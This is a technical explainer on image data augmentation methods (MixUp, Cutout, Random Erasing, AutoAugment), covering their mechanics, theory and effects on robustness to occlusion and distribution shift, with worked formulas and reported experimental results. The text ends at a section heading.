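# MixUp, Cutout and AutoAugment: how they work and what they do for robustness to occlusion and distribution shift

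## How augmentation works and how robustness is measured

Data augmentation randomly alters training examples so that a model learns from more varied data than the original set. Image models commonly train on flipped and cropped copies of photographs. MixUp, Cutout and AutoAugment, which date from 2017 and 2018, go well beyond these changes, and all three can raise accuracy on ordinary test photographs. How much they help with images unlike the training images is less clear, and depends a good deal on how the images differ.

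### Hidden objects and changed conditions

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in a camera image. Suppose one is trained on clear daytime scenes with people in full view, then used on a foggy morning when a parked car hides a person from the waist down. The car causes occlusion, which means that part of the object is out of view. The fog causes a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Either can occur without the other. If the training set had included many half-hidden people, the parked car would still make the person harder to detect, but the occlusion would not be a distribution shift.

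Occlusion alone can make a detector miss many pedestrians. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) found that a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones on KITTI, a set of German road scenes. The training images also came from KITTI, so a change of source cannot explain the gap, though distance might explain a little of it because the occluded people stood farther away on average. The effect also depends on which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from European cities. For one of them, ALFNet, the miss rate at middling confidence thresholds was about 20 to 22 percentage points higher when a hip was hidden, but only 4 to 5 points higher when an eye was hidden. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's hips is therefore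 a bad case.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates environmental occlusion, where an object in the scene covers the person, from crowd occlusion, where other pedestrians do. In crowd occlusion, the covering surface includes other people's arms and legs. Cutout's blank square does not closely resemble either kind of occlusion.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in bad weather and at night. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision (the share of reported objects that are real) over recall levels (the share of real objects found) and over classes, with higher scores being better. For pedestrians, the score fell by 9–13% in fog and by 35–49% at night. But the bad-weather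 images came from a different collection, and the scores for buses rose in fog for all five detectors, although fog presumably does not make buses easier to find. Either something besides the weather differed between the collections, or chance played a part, since the foggy images contained only 23 buses.

### Training on a sample and on its surroundings

Most research on these augmentation methods uses image classification, a simpler task than detection. A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The label for each training image is usually one-hot, meaning a row of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. For the classes dog, cat and horse, a photograph of a dog has the label (1, 0, 0).

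Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_{k} y_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ and $y_k$ is the label's entry for that class. With a one-hot label only the correct class counts. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.36, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. The formula also works for a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes (0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, say).

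What a developer would like to minimize is the expected loss over all the images the model might ever meet. Nobody has that distribution. Ordinary training minimizes the average over the $n$ collected examples instead:

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an image and $y_i$ its label. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, as Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*. Fog that appears only in the test images breaks that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the formula checks the model only at the $n$ training points, so a large network can reach a low average loss by memorizing the examples, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup*.

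Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), proposed a repair. ERM in effect treats the world as a set of isolated points, one for each training example. They replaced each point with a small cloud of probability around it, and minimized the average loss over the clouds:

$$R_{\mathrm{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

The term $P_{x_i}$ is the neighbourhood, or vicinity, of example $i$. If it is a Gaussian centred on the example, the method adds random noise to the inputs, and it reduces to ERM as the Gaussian's width shrinks to zero. For images, a better neighbourhood contains variants that keep the same meaning. Chapelle and his co-authors gave the example of shifting or rotating printed characters. In practice, the software approximates the integral by drawing one random variant of a training image each time the image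 is used.

Flips and crops are the simplest case. The neighbourhood of a dog photograph consists of its mirror image and slightly different framings, all labelled "dog". Someone has to know which changes keep the label correct, because mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d".

Early experiments suggest that neighbourhoods help most when data are scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with ten training examples, Chapelle and colleagues cut the error of a linear classifier to 9.6%, compared with 11.1% for a well-tuned support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time). With eighty examples, the errors were 3.7% and 4.0%. However, these tests used new examples from the same source. Under distribution shift, the neighbourhood must also include variations relevant to the change. For example, flipping an image of a clear scene does not add fog.

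The methods in question all build richer neighbourhoods, and they differ in what they alter:

- MixUp alters pixels and labels, by training on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.
- Cutout and its close relative Random Erasing alter pixels only. They cover part of the image and keep the label as it was. (CutMix, a later hybrid, fills the gap with a piece of another image and adjusts the label to match.)
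- AutoAugment is a search over which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. It keeps the combination with the best validation accuracy, so nothing in the search rewards accuracy in fog unless the validation images contain fog.

### Four ways for test data to differ

"Distribution shift" covers situations with rather little in common, and success on one is weak evidence about another.

*Image corruption* is the easiest kind of shift to study because a program can produce it by adding noise, blur, simulated weather or compression damage to existing test photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls such shifts "synthetic" and reserves "natural" for test sets of unmodified images.

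A fresh sample of the same task is a natural shift. The standard example is ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers made by repeating the collection procedure behind ImageNet, a widely used photograph collection. People score about equally well on the old and new images, but all 78 ordinarily trained models that Taori and his co-authors plotted scored lower on the new ones.

*A new domain* is a larger shift. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, defines it as training and testing on separate sets of domains, such as satellite images of different regions. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested the KITTI-trained detector under a similar shift, using 350 street scenes from Lagos, and its mAP fell from 0.88 to 0.45. They do not attribute the fall to any one cause, since the datasets differ in geography, camera, crowding and annotation rules.

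In *a changed mix of groups*, the same domains appear in training and testing but in different proportions, so a group that was rare in training may be common in use. An average over all test images can hide failure on one group, so *WILDS* typically evaluates a model by its performance on its worst domain.

Occlusion can occur in any of these categories. It counts as a shift when test objects are hidden more often than training objects, or in different ways. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, are separate because they test its worst-case performance, while corruption tests measure its average performance.

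### Datasets and error measures

This research repeatedly uses three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 categories. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 categories. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have a corrupted version for testing, marked with the suffix "-C". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because a network can learn the particular distortions it trains on without coping any better with others.

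Augmentation makes that rule harder to follow, because some of AutoAugment's operations change contrast or brightness, and so do some of the test corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment before comparing methods in *AUGMIX*. Otherwise, AutoAugment's results would partly reflect training on changes similar to the test corruptions.

Clean error is the share of mistakes on unaltered test images from the same source as the training data. Corruption error is the average share of mistakes over the corrupted ones, and on the CIFAR versions it is a plain percentage. ImageNet-C results usually come in a different unit. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors on each corruption $c$, summed over the five strengths $s$, by those of AlexNet, an early network from 2012:

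$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the usual baseline, has an mCE of 76.7, but this is not the percentage of corrupted images it gets wrong. Its score of 57 on brightness changes corresponds to an error rate of about 32%, and its score of 80 on Gaussian noise to about 71%.

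### Better everywhere, or more robust?

Suppose a new augmentation raises accuracy on half-hidden objects from 50% to 56%. Whether it made the model more robust depends on a number that this sentence leaves out. Some invented figures:

| Model | Fully visible | Half hidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B, first augmentation | 86% | 56% | 30 points |
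| C, second augmentation | 80% | 56% | 24 points |

Absolute robustness is a model's score on shifted images, and relative robustness is how little that score drops from clean to shifted images. Models B and C score equally well on hidden objects, so their absolute robustness is the same. B is a better classifier than A in general, but its score drops as much as A's when half the object is hidden. C is no better than A on visible objects, but its score drops less when something covers them, so only C improves relative robustness. A researcher who wants to know whether an augmentation helps a model handle occlusion should distinguish between B and C, even though a user who cares only about hidden objects may well be indifferent.

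A model can make fewer errors than another on corrupted images and still lose more accuracy to the corruption. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47% of JPEG-compressed images and AlexNet about 61%. On clean images their error rates are 23.9% and 43.5%, so compression adds about 23 points to ResNet-50's error and only about 17 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich based a second score, Relative mCE, on these increases, again setting AlexNet at 100. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, although its mCE is much better. They concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet came from higher overall accuracy.

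Relative scores also have problems. A model that does terribly on every image loses no accuracy under shift, and Adhikarla and colleagues accept that it counts as robust under their definition. The choice of formula can also change how two models rank. In the table, A and B lose the same number of points, but B does better on the share of accuracy kept (65% against 62.5%) and worse on error rate, which grows by a factor of 3.1, against 2.5 for A.

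Taori and colleagues get around this by asking what ordinary models do. They fit a trend line through models that had no special robustness training, which gives an expected shifted accuracy $\beta$ for any clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)).$$

If ordinary models with 86% clean accuracy typically reach 56% on hidden objects, B has an effective robustness of zero. Measuring effective robustness requires many comparison models, which many augmentation papers lack. It also has to be read alongside what Taori and his co-authors call "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes (a change in what this report calls absolute robustness). They want both figures to be positive, but one can be positive while the other is negative. In a test on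 neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the trend line, yet for the ResNet-50 models among them, accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training.

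## MixUp: blending pairs of images and labels

The neighbourhoods that Chapelle and colleagues proposed stay close to one training example and keep its label. MixUp, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, extends them to other examples, including those of other classes. A blend of a dog photograph and a cat photograph looks like a double exposure, and its label is partly dog and partly cat. Users don't have to work out which changes keep a label correct, so the same few lines of code also run on sound recordings or spreadsheet rows.

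### The procedure

Training software processes images in minibatches, small groups that it uses for one update of the network's weights (128 images at a time in the CIFAR experiments). With MixUp, each update goes as follows:

1. Take a minibatch and make a second copy of it in random order, so that every image has a random partner.
2. Draw a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$. The published code draws one value for the whole minibatch.
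3. Average each image with its partner, pixel by pixel, and average their labels with the same weights:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

4. Compute the loss on the blends and update the weights as usual.

The setting $\alpha$ controls how even the blends are. The density of $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, which is flat when $\alpha = 1$, so every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda$ is usually near 0 or 1, and about two-thirds of the blends take at least 90% of their weight from one image. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, practically every training image is a single unaltered image and MixUp turns into ERM. At $\alpha = 32$, $\lambda$ lies between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time, so nearly every training image is close to an even mixture.

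Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, the first image is a dog and its partner is a cat. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog photograph and 100 in the cat photograph becomes $0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 100 = 170$. The label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. If the network predicts exactly (0.7, 0.3), the cross-entropy is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.61$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it predicts (0.99, 0.01), the loss is 1.39. On an unblended dog photograph that same confident answer would cost only 0.01. Training on blends therefore makes confident answers expensive wherever two classes mix.

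No prediction can bring the loss on this blend below 0.61, so a MixUp training loss never reaches zero. For $\alpha = 1$ and $C$ equally common classes, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* that the average loss cannot fall below $(C-1)/2C$. That is 0.45 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a training curve that flattens out near 0.45 is a sign of success. The bound is 0.45 because a blend of two different classes has an average loss of at least 0.5, and nine in ten random pairs have different classes.

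Zhang and colleagues also tried blending three or more images, but this took more computation and gave no further gain. Blending only images of the same class did not produce MixUp's gains.

### Accuracy on ordinary test images

The original experiments compared MixUp with ERM on the same networks and training schedules. The CIFAR networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with $\alpha = 1$, and the ImageNet networks in the table used $\alpha = 0.2$.

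| Dataset | Network | ERM error | MixUp error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101, 200 epochs | 22.0% | 20.8% |

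MixUp's gain on ImageNet depended heavily on training time. After 90 epochs, MixUp had improved ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points. Another 110 epochs did not improve ERM but lowered the MixUp error by a further 1.2 points. This makes sense if blending makes the training task harder, since a harder task takes longer to learn. It also fits the finding that $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 helped on ImageNet while large values led to underfitting, meaning that the network failed to learn even the training data well.

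Small networks may lack the capacity for the harder task of fitting blended examples. On one-second recordings of spoken commands, MixUp with $\alpha = 0.2$ cut the test error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that larger models would tolerate larger $\alpha$ and so benefit more.

All these figures are clean errors, so they leave open whether MixUp also improves relative robustness.

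### Which ingredient matters

MixUp changes images and labels together, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, training PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ran each variant at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a network can fit the training data.

| What changes in training | Error, weight decay 0.0001 | Error, weight decay 0.0005 |
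|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Inputs mixed, label of the heavier image kept | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Labels smoothed by a fixed 10%, inputs untouched | 5.33% | 5.17% |
| Inputs mixed, labels smoothed by a fixed 20% | 4.98% | 5.06% |
| Inputs and labels mixed, partners from the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Inputs and labels mixed, random partners (MixUp) | 4.24% | 4.68% |

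At the lower weight decay, mixing the inputs alone reduced the error by 0.36 points, and mixing the labels to match reduced it by another 0.93. When the labels were softened by a fixed amount, regardless of $\lambda$, the error stayed near 5%, so soft labels alone do not explain the improvement. The network seems to benefit from labels that match the proportions of the blend.

Each image also needed varied blending partners. Blending each image with one of its near neighbours lost more than half of the gain, which suggests that the space between dissimilar images matters, where ERM has no training data.

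The size of the improvement depends on weight decay, because MixUp does better with the lower setting and ERM with the higher one. If each method gets its better setting, the error rates are 4.24% for MixUp and 5.18% for ERM, a gain of 0.94 points instead of 1.29. With 10,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has an uncertainty of about 0.2 points from sampling alone, so MixUp's lead over the other variants is probably real, but the ranking among those variants is unreliable.

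MixUp works better with low weight decay. Weight decay is a regularizer, meaning that it discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and a network that already has one regularizer needs less of another. MixUp therefore appears to act as a regularizer too.

### Training on wrong labels

If MixUp discourages memorization, it should help most when memorization does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and left the test labels intact. With half the labels corrupted, test error at the end of training was 44.6% for the ERM network and 12.7% for the MixUp network.

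The training errors explain the gap. By the end, the ERM network reproduced more than 99% of the random labels, which it could only have done by memorizing individual images. The MixUp network's predictions differed from about 86% of the random labels, while its error on the correctly labelled training images was under 6%. To memorize one bad label under MixUp, a network would have to fit blends of that image with many others, in changing proportions. Fitting a rule that holds for most of the images is presumably easier.

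The 32-point gap is partly due to measuring error at the end of training. ERM's test error fell to 18.8% midway through training, before the network began to memorize, while MixUp's lowest error was 11.3%. Someone with a clean validation set could have stopped training early and reduced the gap to 7.5 points. MixUp also beat dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the leading method for this problem, but by a smaller margin (12.7% against 15.5% at the end of training).

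These results used $\alpha = 32$, the best of four values tried and about a hundred times the setting that worked on ImageNet. A developer who expects many wrong labels would thus want much stronger blending than one who trusts the labels. This robustness to faults in the training data does not necessarily carry over to faulty or unfamiliar test images.

### Why blending acts as a regularizer

Zhang and colleagues argued that MixUp encourages a network to behave linearly between training examples, so that its prediction shifts steadily from dog to cat as the blended image does. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by testing networks at points between pairs of training images. The network trained with MixUp was less likely to predict a class that matched neither image in the pair, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. This is weak evidence of broader benefits, because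 the test points were made by the same kind of blending as the training points.

A more exact account comes from Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*. They proved that MixUp is equivalent to ordinary training on data that someone has first shrunk toward its average and then disturbed with a particular kind of noise. The proof looks at each blend from the side of its heavier image. Let $\theta$ be the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and let $\bar\theta$ be its average. Image $i$ enters the blend with weight $\theta$. Its partner is random, so on average the partner is simply the mean image $\bar{x}$, with the mean label $\bar{y}$. The blends built on image $i$ therefore centre on

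$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar\theta (x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar\theta (y_i - \bar{y}),$$

and the MixUp loss is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta, j}\, \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i + \varepsilon_i\big).$$

The noise terms $\delta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ average to zero. After some rearranging, the noise in the image is

$$\delta_i = (\theta - \bar\theta)(x_i - \bar{x}) + (1-\theta)(x_j - \bar{x}),$$

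and $\varepsilon_i$ has the same form with labels in place of images.

When $\alpha = 1$, $\theta$ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, so $\bar\theta = 3/4$ and every image and label moves a quarter of the way to the dataset average. If the mean brightness at some pixel is 120, a value of 200 becomes 180. With ten equally common classes, the label's entry for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.775 and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.025. This change to the labels is label smoothing, an older regularizer that spreads a fixed share of probability over all the classes. When $\alpha = 0.2$, $\bar\theta$ is about 0.90, so images and labels move only about a tenth of the way.

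The noise raises or lowers the contrast of the image and adds a faint copy of its partner image. Gaussian noise, as in Chapelle and colleagues' original example, disturbs every pixel independently and produces speckle. MixUp's noise moves an image in directions in which real images differ, and also changes the label accordingly.

The network therefore trains on images with lower contrast, on average, than those it receives at test time. Carratino and colleagues proposed reducing the contrast of test images in the same way, which takes one extra line of code, and reported improvements in accuracy and calibration.

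To see what the noise does, they used a second-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the loss near each shrunken example with a quadratic approximation. The first-order terms vanish because the noise averages to zero. The ordinary loss on the shrunken data remains, together with terms that depend on the network's slope and curvature. The case of two classes and a single input number is simple enough to write out. Let $g(x)$ be the network's score and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$ the probability it gives the first class. With $v = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$ and $c = \mathbb{E}[\delta\varepsilon]$, the expected loss at one example is roughly

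$$\ell(p, \tilde{y}) + \frac{v}{2}\Big[p(1-p)\, g'^2 + (p - \tilde{y})\, g''\Big] - c\, g'.$$

The term in $g'^2$ raises the loss where the slope is steep, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the prediction. The last term lowers the loss when the score and the labels rise in the same direction. If we ignore curvature, the two terms balance when the predicted probability changes with $x$ at the rate $c/v$, which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts changes in the label from changes in the input. MixUp therefore favours a steady transition between classes, as Zhang and colleagues had argued informally, whereas a pure smoothness penalty would favour a flat function.

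Linjun Zhang, Zhun Deng and colleagues also used a Taylor expansion in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (2020). Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues summarize the result in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (2021): MixUp approximately minimizes the ordinary loss plus a regularization term that depends on the data. Linjun Zhang's team connected this term to robustness against adversarial examples and, for certain families of models, to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A low Rademacher complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test error.

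Both expansions assume that the disturbance is small. At $\alpha = 1$ it is not, because the partner image has a weight of one quarter on average and sometimes nearly one half. The rewriting as shrunken data plus noise is still exact, but the slope and curvature terms are best treated as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Sometimes there is no effect. For a linear model with an intercept and squared loss, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, showed that

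$$R_{\mathrm{MixUp}}(w) = (1 - 2c_\alpha)\, R_{\mathrm{emp}}(w) + 2c_\alpha\, (\bar{y} - w^\top \bar{x})^2,$$

where $c_\alpha$ is the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, equal to 1/6 when $\alpha = 1$. The best ERM solution already passes through the average of the data, so the second term is zero there and MixUp selects the same model. A straight line has no bends for MixUp to remove.

### Blends with the wrong label

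Nonlinear models behave differently because several blends can land on the same point with different labels. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that a model minimizes the MixUp loss at any point by predicting the average label of the blends that land there. This can improve the boundary a model learns between classes. When they trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, the ordinary network separated the crescents almost entirely by horizontal position, whereas the MixUp networks learned a boundary that curved with the shapes.

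The same averaging goes wrong when a blend lands on a real example of a class that neither parent has. Researchers call this manifold intrusion, where "manifold" means the region that the real examples of a class occupy. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, illustrate it with three points on a line:

| Position | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | B | A |

An even blend of the two outer points falls at 0. Both points are in class A, so MixUp labels the blend A, but the real example at 0 is in class B. With $\alpha = 1$ and a simple one-parameter classifier, Sohn and colleagues found that the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example, shrank from the best possible 1/2 to 7/16. When they blended only points of different classes, which avoids this conflict, the margin returned to 1/2.

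A smaller margin is tolerable, but stronger blending can cause misclassification. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the same arrangement. At $\alpha = 1$ it gave the middle point a 16% probability of belonging to the outer class, so it classified the point correctly. At $\alpha = 32$ the probability was 60%, so the network misclassified one of its three training examples. A large $\alpha$ concentrates the blends of the outer points around the middle, where they outweigh the real example. The value of $\alpha$ at which this happens depends on the data, and they also constructed datasets on which $\alpha = 1$ fails.

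The best MixUp model and the best ERM model can therefore differ even on the training data. Hanselle and colleagues proved that this happens on some datasets for two models only slightly more complicated than linear least squares. One is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, and the other has the form $b + wx^2$ and is trained with squared loss. The three points above are an example for the second model. If A has the value 1 and B the value 0, the curve $y = x^2$ fits all three points perfectly, so ERM selects it. But a straight line between two points on this curve lies above it, so the blended labels are too high. With $\alpha = 1$, the best fit to the blends is about $0.35 + 0.70x^2$, which predicts 0.35 at the middle point instead of 0.

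How often this happens depends on the kind of data. Sohn and colleagues tested 38 real datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 input features, discarding any blend whose nearest real example had a different class from both examples in the blend. Accuracy rose by more than 1% on 24 of the datasets and changed by no more than 1% on the other 14. Their proposed remedy, GenLabel, keeps these blends but changes their labels. It estimates how the examples of each class are distributed, then labels each blend according to how likely it is under each class.

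Photographs seem to be much safer. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so an average of a dog and a truck is very unlikely to coincide with a photograph of a frog. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that a MixUp-optimal classifier gets every training example right if none of them lies on a line between an example of another class and some third example. They then sampled blends from reduced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and even the closest blend was well away from any image of a third class. Networks trained at $\alpha = 1024$, where almost every input is an even mixture, still came within 1% of ERM's accuracy on the original training images. On ImageNet, however, Zhang and colleagues found that training error on real images rose significantly as $\alpha$ became very large.

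Labels can be wrong even when blends don't collide. A 60/40 blend of a pale cat and a high-contrast dog may look mostly like a dog, yet the label gives most of the weight to the cat. Sohn and colleagues removed the colliding blends from 160 small datasets and replaced the proportional label with one that follows an S-shaped curve, switching more abruptly from one class to the other around the halfway point. Accuracy improved on 87 datasets, stayed the same on 23 and fell on 50. The proportional label often seems to be a poor choice for such data, though the 50 losses suggest that no single curve suits every dataset.

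### When training goes on too long

MixUp's slightly wrong labels reduce accuracy late in training. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without flips or crops. With MixUp, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, and after about 400 it was no longer higher than with ERM, where accuracy did not decline. They saw a similar reversal on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. The decline began sooner with fewer training images. With flips and crops it began much later, even on a tenth of the data, probably because they add images with correct labels.

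Their explanation is that MixUp adds label noise of its own. Unless the true class probabilities change linearly from one image to another, some blends get a label whose leading class is wrong. Neural networks tend to learn the broad pattern in noisy data before the noise, so the network benefits early in training from a vast supply of mostly sensible blends and later starts to fit their errors. This is compatible with MixUp's success with corrupted labels, because blending makes the dataset's own errors hard to memorize and the errors it introduces are milder and take longer to learn.

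Liu and colleagues supported this with a simplified regression model in which only the last layer learns. The bound on its excess error is a sum of terms of the form

$$A\, e^{-2\eta\mu t} + B\,\big(1 - e^{-\eta\mu t}\big)^2,$$

where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how much the data vary in one direction. $A$ reflects the pattern still to be learned and $B$ the noise in the blended labels. At the start, the first part falls while the second barely moves. Each such term is smallest when $e^{-\eta\mu t} = B/(A+B)$, and training beyond that point makes it grow toward $B$. The result is a U-shaped curve like the one in the experiments. It is an upper bound for a regression problem, so it makes the explanation plausible for deep classifiers without proving it.

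Switching from MixUp to ERM partway through training prevented the decline on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. An early switch could lose MixUp's benefit, while by the time of a late switch the network had already begun to fit the noise. The gradient, which determines how the weights are adjusted, dropped to zero immediately after a switch, which suggests that the network had already learned the original images from blends alone.

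## Cutout, Random Erasing and CutMix: removing parts of an image

Cutout completely removes one part of a single image without changing the rest of the image or its label, whereas MixUp leaves every part of both images faintly visible. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, designed it with occlusion in mind. They expected a network trained on partly covered objects to handle covered objects better in use, and to use the whole image instead of a few distinctive features, such as a dog's face.

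### Cutout

Each time the training software loads an image, it does the following:

1. Pick one pixel at random as a centre.
2. Set every pixel in a fixed-size square around it to zero, ignoring any part of the square that falls outside the image.
3. Train on the result with the original label.

The images are normalized before the square is set to zero, so zero is the average value of each colour channel and the square becomes a flat patch of average colour rather than black. DeVries and Taylor recommended this so that the patches would not greatly change the batch statistics, the averages over a minibatch that many networks use to rescale their internal signals.

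The overhang matters more than one might expect. On a 32-pixel CIFAR image, a 16-pixel square fits only if its centre is at least 8 pixels from every edge. Half of the horizontal positions satisfy this and half of the vertical ones, so only about a quarter of the squares lie wholly inside the image. The others lose part of their width, their height or both. On average the square covers 14 pixels in each direction, or

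$$\frac{14 \times 14}{32 \times 32} \approx 19\%$$

of the image. A square that fits hides 25%, and one centred on a corner hides only about 6%.

DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the edge of the image was critical to good performance. They think the network needs some training examples in which most of the image is visible. Keeping every square inside the image but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well, which supports this explanation.

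The first version of Cutout used the network's activations to choose which parts of an image to mask. For each image, DeVries and Taylor stored the most strongly activated feature map, a grid showing where in the image one of the network's learned features responds. In the next epoch, they masked the places where the map's values were above their average. These masks often hid heads, legs or wheels. They dropped this method because squares at random positions performed just as well and needed no stored maps.

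### Random Erasing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, proposed almost the same idea in the same year, but varied the size and shape of the hole. With their settings for classification, the procedure for an image of area $S$ is:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5 or more, leave the image as it is and stop.
2. Draw an area $S_e$ between 2% and 40% of $S$.
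3. Draw an aspect ratio $r_e$ (height divided by width) between 0.3 and 3.3.
4. Compute the rectangle's height and width, $H_e = \sqrt{S_e r_e}$ and $W_e = \sqrt{S_e / r_e}$.
5. Draw a random point in the image for the rectangle's top left corner.
6. If the rectangle fits inside the image, give each of its pixels a random value from 0 to 255. If it does not, go back to step 2.

Suppose Random Erasing draws an area of 20% and an aspect ratio of 0.5 for a 32-by-32 image. The area is 204.8 pixels, so the height is $\sqrt{204.8 \times 0.5} \approx 10$ and the width is $\sqrt{204.8 / 0.5} \approx 20$. This rectangle fits only if its top-left corner is in the left 37% and the top 68% of the image, which happens about one time in four.

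Step 6 therefore discards large rectangles more often than small ones. If a program follows the procedure exactly, the rectangles it keeps cover about 14% of the image on average, below the 21% midpoint of the permitted range. Half of the images have no rectangle, so Random Erasing hides about 7% of the average training image, compared with 19% for Cutout with a 16-pixel square.

Zhong and colleagues tried four ways of filling the rectangle, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

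| Fill | Test error |
|---|---|
| No erasing | 5.17% |
| Random value for each pixel | 4.31% |
| Average ImageNet colour | 4.35% |
| Black | 4.62% |
| White | 4.85% |

The first two fills performed almost equally well. Black and white did worse, perhaps because a large block at either extreme changes the statistics of the image, a problem DeVries and Taylor avoided by filling with the average. Even a white block was better than no erasing, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding part of the image rather than from what replaces it.

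The other settings made little difference. With erasing probabilities and maximum areas between 0.2 and 0.8, the average error was 4.48%. But Zhong and colleagues compared these settings by their test error, so the best setting's 4.31% is probably slightly too low. DeVries and Taylor chose their square sizes on a separate validation set.

### Why the hole has to be in one piece

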